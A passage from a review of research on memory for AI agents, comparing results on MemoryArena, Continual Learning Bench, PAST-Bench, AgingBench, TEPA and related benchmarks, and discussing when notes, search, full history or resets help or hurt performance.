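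The next table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5-mini completed with each kind of memory. A shopping or travel task counts as completed only if every subtask is right, while a search or formal reasoning task needs only a correct final answer.

| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Search | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% |
| Letta | 0% | 0% | 16% | 11% | 45% |
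| Mem0 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 18% | 25% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 0% | 0% | 15% | 19% | 25% |
| Mirix | 0% | 0% | 10% | 18% | 35% |
| ReasoningBank | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% | 35% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0% | 0% | 28% | 18% | 40% |
| Embedding retrieval | 0% | 0% | 23% | 25% | 50% |
| MemoRAG | 0% | 0% | 22% | 24% | 40% |
| GraphRAG | 0% | 0% | 4% | 23% | 60% |

Most of the memory systems beat the full history only in search, where the text from a single subtask can exceed 120,000 tokens. Physics has only 20 tasks, so each one is worth five points. The memory systems took 90 to 133 seconds per subtask, compared with 74 for the full history.

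He and colleagues contrast these scores with results on LoCoMo, a test of questions about long earlier conversations, on which current memory systems come close to the maximum. LoCoMo questions indicate what to look up, whereas in MemoryArena the agent has to work out which earlier facts matter. In one shopping task, the agent had bought a compact soundbar and now needed a wall mount for the television. Under the task's rules, compact soundbars do not go with low-profile mounts. Keyword search returned the rules but not the details of the soundbar, so the agent bought a low-profile mount. With the full history in context, it bought the right one.

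Small error rates also compound over long chains of tasks. An agent that gets each purchase right 90% of the time completes only 53% of six-item bundles.

But memory explains only part of the low scores, since the agent did badly even with the full history. In travel planning, it met 48% of the constraints at the shallowest level of dependency, but only 15% of those four levels deep. He and colleagues then replaced its long history with the correct results of earlier subtasks and short summaries of how to do them. This raised success by 1.6 points in shopping, 5 in travel, 5 in search and 16 in mathematics. In replies to reviewers, they also reported that supplying the correct results without the summaries changed no score by more than one point. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from shortening the history, and a good summary can help an agent more than a full transcript.

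### The missing baseline

MemoryArena's main results include no run without memory. The replies to reviewers mention a "no-memory" agent, but it has its full history in context. A reviewer asked for a version that ran the whole chain of tasks in one long session. He et al. declined because the long context would itself lower performance. The results therefore cannot be used to calculate how much worse agents perform without memory, or how much of that loss summaries and handoff notes recover.

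An agent without memory might do better than expected. Each shopping step offers five products, three of which are compatible with the earlier purchases, and the agent has to choose, say, the cheapest compatible one. An agent that has forgotten everything can choose the cheapest of the five, which is correct three times out of five if compatibility is unrelated to price. Assuming it always gets the first purchase right, it would complete about 67% of the steps and 8% of the bundles.

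With the full history, GPT-5-mini completed 58% of the steps and 1% of the bundles, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 79% and 12%. The external memory systems, all running on GPT-5-mini, completed 27 to 56% of the steps. These figures are hard to interpret as measures of memory because an agent might do as well by simply comparing products. GPT-5-mini often failed at this comparison, and in one example it bought a $19.99 face cream without looking at a suitable one for $13.45. *GAAMA* (2026) points out that prices and ratings are not in the prompt, so the agent has to open the product pages to find them.

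Some of the search tasks have a different weakness because many answers satisfy the first subtask. In one example from the paper, the agent first had to identify a person whose undergraduate and graduate degrees came from different universities. It chose Barack Obama, an arbitrary guess, and kept that answer through every later condition. It finally named Obama, with 95% confidence, as the answer to a question about a scientific paper's authors.

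### Later results on MemoryArena

Newer models have not solved the hardest environments. *FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-terra with the full history, and the model completed 42.5% of the mathematics tasks but none of the 150 shopping bundles. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also completed no bundles, and it completed one of the 270 trips.

In another rerun, *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared their own commercial memory system with three alternatives. All four scored zero on travel, and only the agent with the full history completed any of the 150 shopping bundles, succeeding on one. MemoryLake had the highest average across the five domains, 20.5% against 13.6% for the next best, but it beat Mem0 in mathematics by a single task and the confidence intervals overlapped.

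The larger reported gains come from systems that organise memory by the course of the task. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Semantic Organization* that searching for similar text breaks up the chain of decisions that led to the current step. For example, an earlier purchase may limit the next one without resembling it. Their system, MAGE, summarises each subgoal when the agent completes it, checks the summary for errors, and always gives the agent the whole sequence of summaries leading to the current step. On MemoryArena, its average success rate was 7.8 to 20.4 points higher than the alternatives achieved, and it used 55.1% fewer tokens than the full history.

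Li and colleagues' system, FlowState, keeps an index of past decisions and lets the agent open the details, including the original tool results, when it needs them. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it used 43.2% fewer tokens than the full history and raised the average success rate by 4.55 points. It completed 8 of the 150 shopping bundles and 2 of the 270 trips.

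## Experiments in which each task can be solved alone but experience could help

In MERIT, agents without memory completed none of the dependent tasks, because the fact they needed was available only from memory. In a lot of ordinary work, experience helps but isn't required. A new employee can answer a question about the company's sales database on their first day by looking through the tables, but a colleague with a year's experience answers faster and makes fewer mistakes. Several benchmarks test agents on this kind of work. Each task includes everything the agent needs to solve it, so the memory gain measures how much the agent benefits from reusing what it learned in earlier tasks.

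### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues published Continual Learning Bench in June 2026. It has six tasks, each a sequence of problems that share a hidden structure.

| Task | What the agent does | Problems | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum monitoring | Reports which radio channels are occupied after each scan | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including those silent at the moment |
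| Codebase adaptation | Fixes bugs in two open-source Python projects | 19 | Where the main code is and how to run the tests |
| Cohort studies | Estimates survival rates for 36 groups of patients from a series of biased studies | 20 | Which factors affect survival in every study |
| Database exploration | Answers questions about an unfamiliar database | 40 | What the obscure column names mean |
| Poker | Plays hands against opponents with fixed strategies | 120 | How each opponent bets |
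| Sales prediction | Forecasts demand for a furniture retailer | 12 | Growth rates and the effect of prices |

A model cannot know these things from its training. For instance, the disease in the cohort studies and the furniture retailer are both fictional. In the codebase task, each bug comes with a fresh copy of the project, so nothing in the environment carries over from one bug to the next.

Asawa and colleagues measure the memory gain on each problem by also running the same system without access to the earlier problems and comparing the two rewards. Whatever makes a problem easy or hard for that system affects both rewards, so the difference should show only the effect of experience. They then average each reward over the sequence and compute the normalised gain defined earlier. The overall score is the unweighted average over the six tasks.

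The benefit of memory can vary widely among the six, as results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context show. In sales prediction, where a perfect forecast scores 1, it averaged 0.43 without memory and 0.83 with it, closing 71% of the gap to a perfect score (the normalised gain). In poker, it won 2.64 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) per hand without memory and 2.83 with it. The normalised gain was only 3%, because the maximum is 9.49, the estimated winnings of an expert who knows the opponents' strategies.

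### The database task

In the database task the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon reviews of office products, electronics and musical instruments. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer earns

reward = 1 − queries used / 15

A wrong answer earns nothing. One question is how many verified purchases the electronics data contains. The electronics reviews are in a table called g2_reviews, whose vrf column holds a 1 for each verified purchase. An agent that learned this from earlier questions needs one query and earns 0.93. Asawa and colleagues estimate that an agent without memory would need two or three queries and earn 0.87 or 0.80.

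Looking things up again therefore lowers the score only slightly, while mistakes lower it much more. The electronics table gives prices in whole cents and the other two tables give them in dollars, so an agent that misses this can be wrong by a factor of 100. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 scored an average of 0.16 per question. If a correct answer typically earned 0.80, the model got about one question in five right.

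After question 20, the database changes. The electronics table gains a column of updated prices but keeps the old price column. A new table of musical-instrument attributes replaces the old one, which stays in the database under a different name with some of its rows missing. Some queries that used to be correct still run but now return wrong answers, so an agent that relies on what it learned has to notice the change and correct itself.

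Over all 40 questions, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.38 with its full history. In Claude Code, which ran the whole sequence as one conversation and compacted the conversation as it grew, the same model scored 0.21 without memory and 0.55 with memory.

### Full history, notepads and memory systems

The next table gives the overall results from the June 2026 paper. The benchmark's live leaderboard differs slightly.

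| System | Model | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 10.2% | $49.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.50 |
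| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 8.0% | $7.60 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27.20 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | −0.2% | $13.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14.30 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | −5.6% | $15.20 |

With a notepad, the agent keeps its own structured notes, and the harness inserts them at the start of each step. ACE maintains a playbook that it revises after every problem. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compacts its history automatically, as Claude Code does.

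The best system closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Sales prediction accounted for nearly half of that gain, and the system closed an average of about 16% of the gap on the other five tasks. A perfect score is out of reach in some tasks. In the database task, for example, it would require 40 correct answers without a single exploratory query.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that dedicated memory systems do worse than simply keeping the history. This holds for ACE, which cost more than three times as much as the full history with the same model and gained less than half as much. It does not hold for Mem0, which matched the full history on gain at the same cost, though its reward was five points lower. They tested too few systems to say much about memory systems in general, and their sequences were short enough to make keeping most of the history practical, which it would not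 be on a job lasting months.

### Gain and reward can disagree

With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad's normalised gain was 18.2%, not far below the 25.4% for the full history. Its normalised reward was 3.5%, against 22.3%. The two measures use different starting points. The gain compares a system with itself without memory, while the reward compares every system with GPT-5.4 working without memory:

normalised reward = (average reward with state − GPT-5.4's reward without state) / (maximum reward − GPT-5.4's reward without state)

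A reward of 0% therefore means that the system with all its experience did as well as GPT-5.4 with none. The breakdown below applies the two formulas to the scores Asawa and colleagues report for each task.

| Task | Gain, full history | Gain, notepad | Reward, full history | Reward, notepad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum monitoring | 24% | 23% | 24% | 23% |
| Codebase adaptation | 23% | 8% | 3% | −7% |
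| Cohort studies | 7% | 16% | −10% | −79% |
| Database exploration | 25% | 11% | 28% | 16% |
| Poker | 3% | −25% | 21% | −2% |
| Sales prediction | 71% | 75% | 69% | 70% |
| Average | 25.4% | 18.2% | 22.3% | 3.5% |

Cohort studies account for about 11.5 of the 18.8 points between the two rewards. Their score measures how much better the agent's estimates are than a crude guess that gives every patient group the study's overall survival rate. Over the 20 studies, the notepad system scored −1.58 without its notes and −0.78 with them. Both scores are worse than the crude guess, but the improvement counts as a gain. With the full history, the same model went from 0.58 to 0.76.

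One transcript shows how notes can fail to help. By the fifteenth study, the agent had notes on variables from earlier studies that were relevant to the groups it could not observe directly, but it decided that those groups belonged to another study and gave all 28 the same estimate.

The notepad's gain may also be partly luck. Asawa and colleagues averaged five runs with state but ran each system only once without it, so their margins of error leave out chance variation in the baseline. Oddly, the same model scored −1.58 in the notepad system without notes and 0.58 in another system without history. If the notepad system's baseline had been 0.58, its average gain over the six tasks would have been about 7%, not 18.2%. The instructions for keeping notes may have made the model worse when it had no notes, or it may have had a bad run.

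### What the notes recovered

The table below gives rough recovery shares calculated from the paper's native scores, treating the full-history score as the uninterrupted run and the same system's memoryless score as the wipe. All four tasks have a maximum score of 1. The table omits cohort studies and poker, where the full history hardly helped and a share would be meaningless. It also omits GPT-5.4's codebase result, where the gain was smaller than its margin of error.

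| Task | Model | No memory | Notepad | Full history | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum monitoring | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 96% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 46% |
| Codebase adaptation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 63% |
| Database exploration | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 53% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 82% |
| Sales prediction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 101% |
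| | GPT-5.4 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 80% |

Notes recovered from less than half to all of the loss, depending on the task and the model. In theory, spectrum monitoring should be the easiest case for notes, because the agent only needs to carry forward a list of 13 channels. Sonnet 4.6 did nearly as well with notes as with the full history, but GPT-5.4 recovered less than half of the loss. In sales prediction, the agent's working folder also persists from one year to the next, so its code and saved data remain available even if the notes omit them.

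Mem0, tested only with GPT-5.4, recovered 53% in spectrum monitoring, 61% in sales prediction and 140% in the database task, where it beat the full history.

Asawa and colleagues also split each gain by when it appeared. One part comes from the first problem after the task changes, such as the first question after the database migration, when only experience from before the change can help. The rest comes from the problems between changes. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad gained the most on the first problems after a change, while systems that kept the full history or ran in Claude Code learned mostly between changes. The split is only a rough guide because the first part is based on very few problems. In the database task, it covers two of the 40 questions, and one of those has no earlier experience to draw on.

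### PAST-Bench

A second benchmark, *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, August 2026), tests personal agents, which keep a user's preferences, files and working procedures from one session to the next. It has 204 sessions grouped into 26 scenarios. Early sessions in a scenario give the agent something to learn, and later ones test whether the agent uses what it learned. Each test session runs twice with the same prompt, tools, grader and random seed, and the only difference is whether the agent can access what it saved earlier.

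The scenarios fall into four types:

- *Memory* (5 scenarios): the agent has to apply a preference or rule that came up in an earlier session.
- *Procedural reuse* (8): it has to repeat a technical workflow with several steps.
- *Information gathering* (6): the answer is in its store from the start, and it has to think of looking there.
- *Update* (7): it has to use a corrected fact or rule in place of the old one.

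The table shows scores on a scale from 0 to 1 for seven models in Hermes, an open-source harness for personal agents. Each score is an average over three runs.

| Model | Without saved state | With it | Gain | Memory | Procedures | Information | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.75 | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.19 | +0.07 | +0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | +0.20 | +0.32 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.29 |
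| GLM-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.71 | +0.20 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +0.11 | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.67 | +0.19 | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.57 | 0.73 | +0.17 | +0.33 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.50 | 0.67 | +0.17 | +0.33 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.18 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.53 | 0.66 | +0.13 | +0.26 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.12 |

Averaged over the models, saved state added 0.30 on memory scenarios and 0.26 on update scenarios, but only 0.10 on procedures and 0.08 on information gathering. Memory and update scenarios are more like MERIT, because the deciding fact appears in an earlier session and is missing from the later prompt. An agent that has forgotten a procedure can often work it out again. This pattern matches theory and suggests that the penalty for forgetting is perhaps a third as large where a task can be solved alone.

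The seven models scored within 0.08 of one another without saved state, and their gains from it ranged from 0.13 to 0.24. Part of that variation is chance, since MiniMax-M2.7's gain had a spread of 0.04 over three runs.

To check that gains came from learning, Xue and colleagues added control sessions in which the relevant state was missing, out of date or mixed with similar but irrelevant information. They accepted a gain only if it was larger than what shortcuts or other explanations could produce in those controls. They also scored whether the agent had saved and then read the information it needed.

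The harness made as much difference as the model. With MiniMax-M2.7, the gain was +0.13 in both the Hermes and nanobot harnesses, +0.12 in ZeroClaw and −0.08 in Agent-Zero. Unlike Hermes's gain, nearly all of nanobot's came from update and information-gathering scenarios, and nanobot showed less evidence than Hermes of having saved information and read it back.

Xue and colleagues then tried to improve Hermes. One change made the agent read its saved state before giving any answer that depended on it. The gain from saved state rose from +0.13 to +0.17, but the score with saved state fell from 0.66 to 0.55, which implies that the score without it fell further, from about 0.53 to 0.38. Requiring the agent to check its memory probably gets in the way when the memory is empty. Choosing by the gain alone would again have meant picking the worse agent.

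### Saved but never shown

Experience cannot help if the harness never shows it to the agent. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an example from Continual-ARC, a benchmark that tests whether agents improve with experience. One harness saved a rule for every recurring puzzle. For each task, it selected six memory entries to show the agent before it had access to the task. In 154 cases, a puzzle came back and the right rule was in the store, but the harness showed the agent that rule in 40 of them (26%).

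If the agent had no other way to find the rule, it could have captured only about a quarter of the possible benefit, however good the rules were. In MERIT's pilot, by contrast, embedding retrieval delivered the right fact about nine times in ten, and the weak point was how the agents used it. The Continual-ARC harness had the same difficulty as the condenser in Tirmazi and colleagues' theory, which must choose what to keep before it receives the question. The harness can easily avoid this by waiting until it has the task and then searching the store.

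### Do newer models gain more from notes?

In *The components of agent memory* (November 2026), Anthropic ran the database task from Continual Learning Bench on several generations of Claude. Each question began in a fresh session, and only the files in a memory folder carried over. The agent could read and write these files, and it learned the correct answer after each question. The average rewards below come from a Korean summary, Park (2026), *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*.

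| Model | Without memory | With memory folder | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 | about 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 53% |

For comparison, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad gained 0.09 in the June paper, from 0.18 to 0.28, a normalised gain of 11%. Newer models clearly benefit much more from written notes, but the size of the improvement is less certain because the two studies used different harnesses.

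The scores without memory rose even more. Opus 5.5 scored 0.66 when it started afresh on every question, higher than the best system in the June paper scored with all its experience (0.55). Between Opus 5 and the 5.5 models, the gain from notes shrank because the score with notes barely changed while the score without them went up. On this task, at least, better models have made notes more useful but also less necessary, because an agent that quickly finds its way around an unfamiliar database loses less by forgetting it.

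Better notes explain part of the gain. A Chinese account of the experiments, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), describes an ideal loop in which, after a wrong answer, the agent records the failure, guesses at the cause, tests the guess and writes down a rule for future questions. Sonnet 4.6 got as far as guessing and left scattered files of unchecked theories. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and marked which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 marked answers as confirmed once it had seen the grading. Opus 5 was the first to complete the loop, and most of its entries contained a rule, the evidence for it and warnings about traps.

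Sonnet 4.6 also answered without first reading its notes more than half the time, while Sonnet 5 read them unprompted about nine times in ten. When Anthropic's researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to read its files first and to test its guesses, its score nearly doubled. So much of the reason the older model gained so little was habits that a sentence in the prompt could fix.

Instructions could also reduce the benefit of memory. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of it when told to record only failures. A correct answer often depends on a table name or a conversion that the agent will need again, and a log of failures leaves that out. Both models improved clearly when told only that they had a memory folder.

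Other evidence on whether newer, more capable models learn more from experience is mixed. A blog post at monkfrom.earth quotes Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5 as saying that a persistent file memory improved the model's performance in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. In Anthropic's Pokémon runs, a newer model also got further with far fewer notes. But in the June results for Continual Learning Bench, Opus 4.7 gained less from its full history than the smaller Sonnet 4.6 did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than Gemini 3 Flash.

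### Searching the log or preparing notes

If models keep getting better at finding information, an agent might not need prepared memories. It could keep a complete log of what happened and search it when a question comes up. Kumar (2026) argues for this approach in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*. The title refers to Richard Sutton's essay on how general methods such as search tend to beat systems built on human expertise. Kumar reports that an agent that can query its own event log matches or beats specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks, and that strong models gained nothing from *dreaming*, the industry's name for reorganising an agent's memory between sessions. Kumar's company, Hatchery, sells tools for this kind of search, so it has an interest in the result.

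The argument is that any system that condenses experience in advance has to select what to keep without knowing what will matter. If Mem0, for instance, leaves a detail out of its extracted facts, that detail is unavailable when a later question depends on it. Searching the full log lets the agent choose what is relevant after it has the question. The lower bound on summary length in Tirmazi and colleagues' theorem then no longer applies, because the interpreter can go back to the original data. However, the agent has to take search steps every time it needs something.

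Asawa and colleagues' results give this some support, because the same model usually did better with the full history than with the notepad. But having the history in the context window is different from having to search for it, and Anthropic's researchers found cases where prepared notes add something that search does not.

According to 机器之心, the largest of these experiments used the internal documents of a software company that Anthropic had bought, about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens. Agents running Opus 5 spent up to 128 sessions building a wiki, a set of linked pages that summarised the files by topic. Claude then answered 25 questions, and graders marked the answers against a list of criteria.

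| What the agent could use | Share of criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 building sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 building sessions | 48% |
| Search alone | 53% |
| Search and wiki | 61% |

Search alone beat the wiki alone, which fits Kumar's claim. The combination did best and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. With 25 questions, an eight-point difference could be due to chance. A second test had 24 questions about company mergers, and more than half of the questions required information from several documents. Agents scored 87% with the wiki and 73% with search alone. In a third test, most answers were in a single document that a search would find, and the wiki made no clear difference.

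This probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Search is good at finding a fact written in one place, while a wiki helps when the answer has to be assembled from many places, because an earlier session has already done that work. Questions in the common memory benchmarks indicate what to look up, as He and colleagues observed of LoCoMo, and this favours search. All three tests used collections of documents, though, and the results may not hold for an agent's log of its own work.

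Preparing notes also uses tokens before anyone asks a question. If each of the 128 building sessions used a million tokens (an assumed figure), the wiki would have to be used for 6,400 questions, at a saving of 20,000 tokens each, to make up for the tokens used to build it. Fewer questions would be enough if the better answers were also counted as a benefit. For a small collection, a wiki may never save tokens overall. In one case Claude built a 203-kilobyte wiki from ten documents totaling 115 kilobytes, so an agent would have had less to read in the originals.

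## Experiments in which remembered state lowers performance

More information would never make an ideal agent perform worse, but in some experiments, language model agents did better with no memory or a freshly cleared context than with their history.

### Outdated facts

Memory can lower an agent's performance when the stored facts are out of date. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a stream of 160 small tasks, repeated 50 times. The agent has to choose a suitable tool for each task and records which tool worked for that kind of input. Partway through, the rules reverse without notice, and the tools that used to work start to fail. The table shows success rates during the full reversal, in a simulation and in a version that runs real tools on real files.

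| Memory | Simulation | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only (keeps every record) | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| Last write wins (a new record replaces the old one) | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| No memory | 30.9% | 29.8% |
| Clears everything after it detects failures | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| TEPA | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Append-only memory did well until the rules changed, then kept supplying the old answer. Overwriting old records solved this problem for changed facts in MERIT, but it didn't in this test because the agent saved only its successes. It kept choosing the old tool and failing, so it never had a new success to replace the old record.

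TEPA, the group's own system, also learns from failures. It counts the tasks that supported each record (s) and those that contradicted it (f), and estimates the record's reliability as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). TEPA withdraws a record when this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. A record with ten successes would need 25 failures to fall that low, so TEPA also withdraws any record whose recent success rate drops below 0.34. It archives withdrawn records and can restore them if the old rules return. Most of the remaining failures came in the first few tasks after the reversal.

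This test used no language model. Fixed programs chose the tools, which removed random variation but also made the agent follow its memory more or less mechanically. A language model might notice two failures in a row and try something else. Zhou and colleagues used one, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, for questions about facts that later statements had replaced. It answered 58.3% correctly with append-only memory and 89.0% with either TEPA or simple overwriting. They report no score without memory for these questions. TEPA scored 4% on questions that required combining several facts.

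Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when memory is worse than none. Let ξ be the probability that the memory shows the agent an outdated value, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit of whatever the memory still has right. Append-only memory loses to no memory if

ξη > b

In MERIT, agents without memory almost never succeeded on revised facts, so b was large and even embedding retrieval did far better than no memory. In TEPA's test of changing user preferences, the agent already did well without memory, so stale records could lower its success rate much more than good records could raise it. During the reversal, it succeeded 83.7% of the time without memory and 13.8% with append-only memory. A version of TEPA that tries out each new record before relying on it reached 87.2%, and over the whole stream its success rate was within 0.2 points of the rate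 without memory.

### Decline over a long deployment

Facts also go missing when a memory has been in use for a long time. The AgingBench benchmark, which Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, simulates assistants that work with the same user or project over 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens in all. At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, the agent answers questions about earlier sessions. Accuracy fell over time for most memory systems, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to four causes:

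- *Compression*: the system drops details as it writes and rewrites its memory. They measure this as the share of facts missing from the memory at session 50.
- *Interference*: the fact is still in the memory, but similar entries crowd it out. The measure is the fall in accuracy on facts that are still stored.
- *Revision*: a value has changed and the agent gives an old one. The measure is how often this happens.
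- *Maintenance*: an operator does something to the system that loses facts. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that manages the memory at session 30 and compared the result with a run that kept the same model.

The table gives the first three losses for an older and a newer OpenAI model. Lower is better.

| Memory system | Compression, GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Interference, GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Revision, GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna |
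|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding retrieval | 0% | 0% | 37% | 37% | 57% | 54% |
| Notes the model manages itself | 76% | 9% | 17% | 3% | 50% | 6% |
| Summary | 88% | 56% | 15% | 21% | 56% | 13% |
| Consolidated memory | 88% | 97% | 16% | 17% | 19% | 4% |
| SimpleMem | 8% | 0% | 29% | 11% | 43% | 9% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 8% | 29% | 18% | 87% | 35% |

Embedding retrieval kept the raw history but often failed to return the current value of a fact. The consolidated memory, which is rewritten as the history grows, tracked the latest values of changing facts well but lost nearly all the facts that never changed. Summaries did much better in MERIT's short groups of sessions.

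A stronger model helped only with the parts of the job it performed. The newer model wrote much better notes, which cut the loss from compression from 76% to 9%. With retrieval, where the model only reads what the search returns, the loss from interference stayed at 37%. Claude Haiku 5.5 did better still with its own notes, losing 1% to compression, 3% to interference and 4% to revision.

Replacing the model had almost no effect on the retrieval systems but sometimes had a large effect on memories that the model rewrites. The largest extra loss from a swap was 64 points, in a consolidated memory with Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger model can also lose more facts than a weaker one when it takes over such a memory.

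The errors are hard for a user to notice. As similar entries built up, GPT-4o mini with embedding retrieval rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave somebody else's value. The prompt asked for only the value, which discourages an agent from admitting that it doesn't know. But when Zhu and colleagues asked for work that depended on the value, such as an email to the user's gym, accuracy was lower and most of the failed replies still looked complete, whereas an agent with no memory of the gym has an obvious reason to ask the user about it.

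AgingBench does not establish that such an agent would do better overall, because it compares against agents with the full history in context, not agents with an empty memory. Even with the full history, agents made mistakes when they had to count items across sessions or work out an answer from a series of updates.

### Sessions without a reset

Most benchmarks clear everything between tasks. In *No Reset* (2026), Froger and colleagues removed this reset from GAIA2, a test of general assistants, and SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, so that tasks run one after another in a single session and the conversation, files and earlier actions carry forward. Voss reports in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (2026) that agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable, but gives no scores to show how large the drop was.

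Other experiments also suggest that remembered state lowers performance, though each changes more than the agent's memory. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tests agents on 32 everyday projects, each a chain of subtasks that depend on earlier decisions and files. The best model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one, and no agent finished a whole project. Agents did substantially better on a selection of the same subtasks, scored the same way, when each was run in isolation. Part of that difference must come from errors in earlier steps, which don't affect a subtask run alone.

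*SWE-Residual* (2026) takes coding tasks that an agent solved from a clean start and has the agent try them again with earlier work already in place. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash failed between 61.9 and 81.3% of these tasks. Some of these failures are ordinary variation, because an agent that solves a task half the time will fail half of its repeat attempts even from a clean start. In *CompAct-Bench*, by contrast, inherited files helped a great deal. Those files came from runs that went on to succeed, which probably explains much of the difference.

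*LongDS-Bench* (2026) has agents analyse data over many requests, building up variables and code. By the late stages the agents took 4.3 fewer steps per request than at the beginning, relying more on what they had already built and checking it less. When the researchers reset the working environment once partway through, later accuracy rose on tasks where the agent had been doing badly and fell where it had been doing well. This pattern is plausible, but the comparison overstates it because the researchers sorted the tasks by their scores in the runs without a reset. Tasks that had gone badly by chance would tend to improve on any second run, and tasks that had gone well by chance would tend to get worse.

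*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes running a coding agent for tens of hours. With compaction alone, the agent became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Resetting the session every hour worked better. Five minutes before each reset, the agent received a message telling it to update its memory files, which stayed in its workspace. The paper did not test this fix in a controlled comparison, but developers could easily copy its combination of a handoff note and a fresh start.

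Froger and colleagues propose changing the training instead. Language-model agents usually learn from separate tasks, so they get little practice at working with what earlier tasks left behind. Froger and colleagues' method, sequential reinforcement learning, trains an agent on several tasks in a row, and Voss reports that the benefit carried over to kinds of task not included in training. Chen's (2026) similar framework, Connect the Dots, alternates between solving tasks and updating the agent's notes on its environment.

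*CRONOS* (2026) compares robot controllers trained with and without a reset after each episode, testing them on four tasks in a row. Both groups did about equally well on the first task. On the second, one model, OpenVLA, succeeded 40% of the time when trained without resets and 26% when trained with them. By the fourth, its success rate was nearly twice as high when trained without resets. If language-model agents respond the same way, developers can recover some of the performance lost in long sessions through training.

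### A fresh prompt after a confused conversation

The clearest evidence that old text can mislead a capable model comes from chat without tools. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving word problems, and split each one into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem about making snowballs, the user first asks how long it will take and only later mentions how fast the snowballs melt.

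"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived in pieces over several turns, and the average drop was 39%. When the same pieces came as a list in one message, the models kept about 95% of the score they got with the original instruction. The pieces therefore contained enough information, and the drop came from spreading them over several turns.

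Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the information inside the conversation with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. They averaged the scores over four of the tasks.

| What the model received | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one fresh message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then a recap of all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |
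| Every turn repeats all the pieces so far | 61.8 | 65.3 |

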